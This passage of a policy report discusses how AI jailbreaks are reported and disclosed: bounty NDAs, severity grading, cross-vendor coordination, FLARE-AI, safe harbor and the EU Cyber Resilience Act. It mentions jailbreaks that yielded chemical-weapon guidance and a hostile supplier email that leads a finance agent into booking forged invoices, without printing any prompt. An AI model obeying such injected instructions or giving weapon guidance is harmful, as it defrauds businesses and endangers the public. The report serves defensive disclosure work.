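| Harmless requests blocked | About 1,000 | About 10,000 |

The stricter classifier stops on average one more attack in every million requests, but it also blocks about 9,000 more harmless requests. The rates are invented, but the same problem arises whenever attacks are rare. The extra blocks may be worth it if a single attack could help someone build a biological weapon, but they are much harder to justify for forged invoices.

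A classifier's mistaken blocks do more harm in an agent than in a chat. If an agent's task takes 50 steps and the classifier wrongly stops 0.1% of steps, about 5% of legitimate tasks will fail at some point. At 1%, about 39% will. A vendor testing a fix should therefore run ordinary tasks as well as attacks, and publish both results.

### Publishing an advisory and crediting the finder

Customers of a hosted model usually have no version number to check, so an advisory about a jailbreak would need to give the date of the mitigation, how often the jailbreak worked before and after it, and which of the agent's tools made the jailbreak dangerous. The developer should leave out the exact wording of the prompt, since it may still work on other models.

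OpenAI credits people who find conventional flaws, by name or alias, if they ask. People who find jailbreaks may have more reason to want an alias, because their testing may have broken the developer's usage policy. Only 3 of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared accept anonymous reports. If one person finds a technique and another shows that it works on a finance agent, the developer and the agent's builder would each have a different person to credit.

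### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's criticisms

In August 2026, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, argued that researchers who find dangerous jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to report them. Both have worked on finding jailbreaks, so they have an interest in better terms for finders, but much of their evidence comes from vendors' published rules.

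They complain that many vendors have no channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google's feedback buttons let them label an answer as unsafe but not describe the method behind it, and nobody acknowledged their complaint. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one case, and someone may have acted on the email, but a finder who gets only an automated reply can't tell whether anyone did.

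OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers who join their bounty programs for CBRN jailbreaks to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic bars participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say these terms leave unclear whether a finder may warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw. Under conventional coordinated disclosure, finders are usually asked to stay silent for a few months and may talk privately to other affected parties during that time.

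Their remaining complaint is that developers grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. A developer that advertises its safeguards has a reason to grade a successful jailbreak as minor.

Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has much better terms. Anyone can submit without an NDA, publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure on Anthropic after the US government's action against Fable. That is plausible, but the two kinds of harm also differ. Defenders can patch software once they know about a flaw, but there is no equivalent way to protect a population from a published recipe for nerve gas.

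They ask developers to make four changes now:

- limit NDAs to full prompts and harmful outputs, so that finders can describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and can warn governments and other affected developers at any time;
- publish the criteria for a severe jailbreak, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert;
- keep channels open all year and for many kinds of harm, instead of for a month or two at a time;
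- share data on jailbreaks and defences with each other regularly, and publish how much they share.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse. It would take reports, grade them by one set of criteria, notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at once, and set a limited period of silence while the developers worked on a fix. It would then help finders publish, pay them from a fund supported by the developers, and release figures on how quickly each model was fixed.

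The clearinghouse would remove the conflict of interest in grading, though developers would still be paying for it. It would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which criminals and foreign governments would want to steal. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for any system that centralises information about flaws. A clearinghouse could reduce the risk by deleting full prompts once every affected developer had reproduced them.

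### Reasons vendors give, or may have, for doing less

The NCSC and UK AISI supported public programs for reporting bypasses but warned that sorting and managing the reports could take considerable work, according to Infosecurity Magazine. They advised developers to deal with known weaknesses before opening a program, define clearly what counts as success, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance by giving each one a unique number. This advice supports a narrow scope and a good reporting form, but it doesn't justify having no channel, since people will still find serious jailbreaks and may post them on social media.

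Harmful details are a better reason for secrecy. A prompt that elicits weapon instructions is dangerous as long as it works on some capable model, and the instructions stay dangerous even after every model has been fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, so their proposed NDA still covers prompts and outputs. But this doesn't justify forbidding a finder from ever mentioning that a resolved jailbreak existed.

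Liability may also discourage vendors from answering jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned that creating a record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They also note that in April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill, SB 3444, to limit developers' liability for mass harm, and later withdrew its support. This doesn't prove that any vendor ignored a report for legal reasons. Ignoring one would also be risky, because the finder keeps a copy of the email and a court may think worse of a company that was warned and did nothing.

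Google has made the most technical objection, which is that jailbreaks lack a discrete fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The objection is a good reason not to promise a complete repair by a set date, but a vendor can still acknowledge the report, block the technique and tell the finder what it did.

### Coordinating across vendors

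Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so a report to one developer leaves the others exposed. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have an agreement to share information, but outsiders can't see how much they use it. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a finder could spend a day or more filling in forms to notify a dozen organisations.

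The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated vulnerability reports for conventional software since 1988, and its 2025 notice about two jailbreaks shows how the process works for models. It notified most of the vendors on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published the notice on 25 April. Most vendors therefore had 50 days' warning, and X had 17. Most of the vendors listed had sent no statement by then, but CERT/CC could still publish on schedule, which a finder bound by an NDA could not have done.

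FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is an attempt to make such coordination easier. Longpre and colleagues designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It works as follows:

1. The finder answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question leads to advice on contacting the authorities, and the form accepts no material.
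2. The finder fills in six required fields and as many as 30 in all, depending on the earlier answers.
3. The software produces a report in a standard format that other systems can read automatically. The finder can download it without FLARE-AI storing a copy.
4. The finder chooses who should receive it from a list of suggested developers, coordinators and databases.

The form accepts every kind of flaw, so the finder never has to decide whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. CERT/CC is one possible recipient. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the center's staff will review the reports, check whether other vendors have the same weakness and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with all of them. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notices.

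FLARE-AI is still a demonstration, and Zhu and colleagues say that only a few organisations receive reports from it directly. It can't oblige any of them to act. In the case of the supplier's email, a finder could use FLARE-AI to reach the model developer, but the agent's builder may be a small company that isn't on any list. The developer would then have to pass the warning on to the builder, since it knows who buys access to its model.

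CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, take in jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models, rate them and authorise public disclosure. With this process in place, officials could have examined the Fable bypass before deciding how to respond. But finders may be reluctant to give a government agency control over publication, particularly one that might want to use the jailbreak.

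### Legal protection for people who test agents

Vendors that invite vulnerability reports often offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that this promise may not cover jailbreaks. Testing whether a model will produce harmful content breaks most developers' usage policies, and a vendor that excludes jailbreaks from its security program may also have excluded them from the safe harbor.

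A developer could solve much of this by extending its safe harbor to jailbreak tests and promising not to suspend the accounts of people who follow its rules. But it could not waive the criminal law on illegal images or give permission on behalf of other companies. OpenAI, for example, requires researchers who test its agents' connections to outside tools to also follow the terms of the companies that run those tools.

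Testing the attack in the supplier's email requires permission from three parties. The developer can allow tests of the model and the builder can allow tests of the agent, but only the business can allow an outside researcher to send a hostile email to its finance agent. Builders could avoid most of this problem by offering researchers a test copy of the agent with a fictional company's accounts.

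### Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act cover a jailbroken agent?

Most of the duties described so far are voluntary, but the EU has made some reporting compulsory. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect the security of their products, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available.

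The law could cover a jailbroken agent, but only under several conditions. The case must involve a product with digital elements, which Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) defines as software or hardware together with its "remote data processing solutions". Remote processing counts if the manufacturer designed the software for it, or took responsibility for its design, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. An agent that customers install and that relies on the builder's own servers fits this definition well. A service used only through a website is a more doubtful case. So is a model that the builder rents from another company, because the builder did not design it. The law firm Noerr says the Commission's July 2026 guidance addresses which software services the law covers. That guidance isn't binding, but according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*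 (2026), authorities are expected to consult it.

There also has to be a manufacturer, which Springlex's *Annex VIII Conformity assessment procedures* defines as whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The company that sells the finance agent qualifies, but a business that built one only for its own accounts department doesn't seem to, because it doesn't market the agent.

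The same page defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition doesn't require a mistake in code, and "susceptibility" fits a model that attackers can persuade with hostile emails well. A vendor that excludes jailbreaks from its bounty program could therefore still have to report a jailbreak, because its own definition doesn't change the legal definition.

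ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the reporting platform. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a vulnerability as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration would not start the 24-hour deadline, but a criminal's false invoice probably would once the agent's builder learned of it. The case of the employee without billing rights might also count as active exploitation, since the employer who owns the system gave no permission. The law applies much less clearly to a user who jailbreaks a chatbot to get the text of an invoice, because no product has failed to protect anyone's data or functions.

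The duty to report severe incidents might apply even if a vendor denied there was a vulnerability. ENISA describes such incidents as events that harm, or could harm, a product's ability to protect the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or functions. A false ledger entry harms integrity. It is less clear whether one invoice would count as severe, but an attack that billed customers through hundreds of companies' agents probably would.

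The final deadline can also work for jailbreaks, because a mitigating measure is enough to start the 14 days. A vendor could report that it had added an approval step or blocked the technique without claiming to have made the model immune. Most of the law's other obligations apply from 11 December 2027.

### Duties that vendors could adopt now

Vendors can take on most of these duties without calling jailbreaks vulnerabilities. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a disclosure process for AI flaws in general, because people who report harms from AI have mostly relied on improvised arrangements. The NCSC and UK AISI also use a separate name. According to Professional Security, they set out principles for "Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes" and bounty programs alongside them.

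A model developer could open a year-round reporting channel, acknowledge each report within a few days, give it a number and tell the finder the outcome. It could publish its criteria for severity and its rule for reproducing a jailbreak, including the number of attempts. It could require confidentiality only for dangerous details and for a fixed period, protect good-faith testers from legal action, and warn other developers when a technique works on their models. Anthropic already does several of these things for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, so those steps are practical for at least one kind of harm.

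An agent's builder could publish a contact address, provide a test copy, and keep a record of known bypasses to retest whenever it adds a tool or the model changes. This would help its customers whether the next false invoice came from a jailbreak or from an injection that the model had no reason to refuse.

Some duties do depend on whether a jailbreak is classed as a vulnerability. The CVE Program's rules allow CVE records only for vulnerabilities, and EU law requires the 24-hour report on active exploitation only for vulnerabilities. A deadline for a complete fix makes little sense for a flaw that vendors can reduce but not eliminate. A developer could instead promise to decide within 30 days whether to block a reported technique, and to give the finder and affected builders its reasons if it decides not to.
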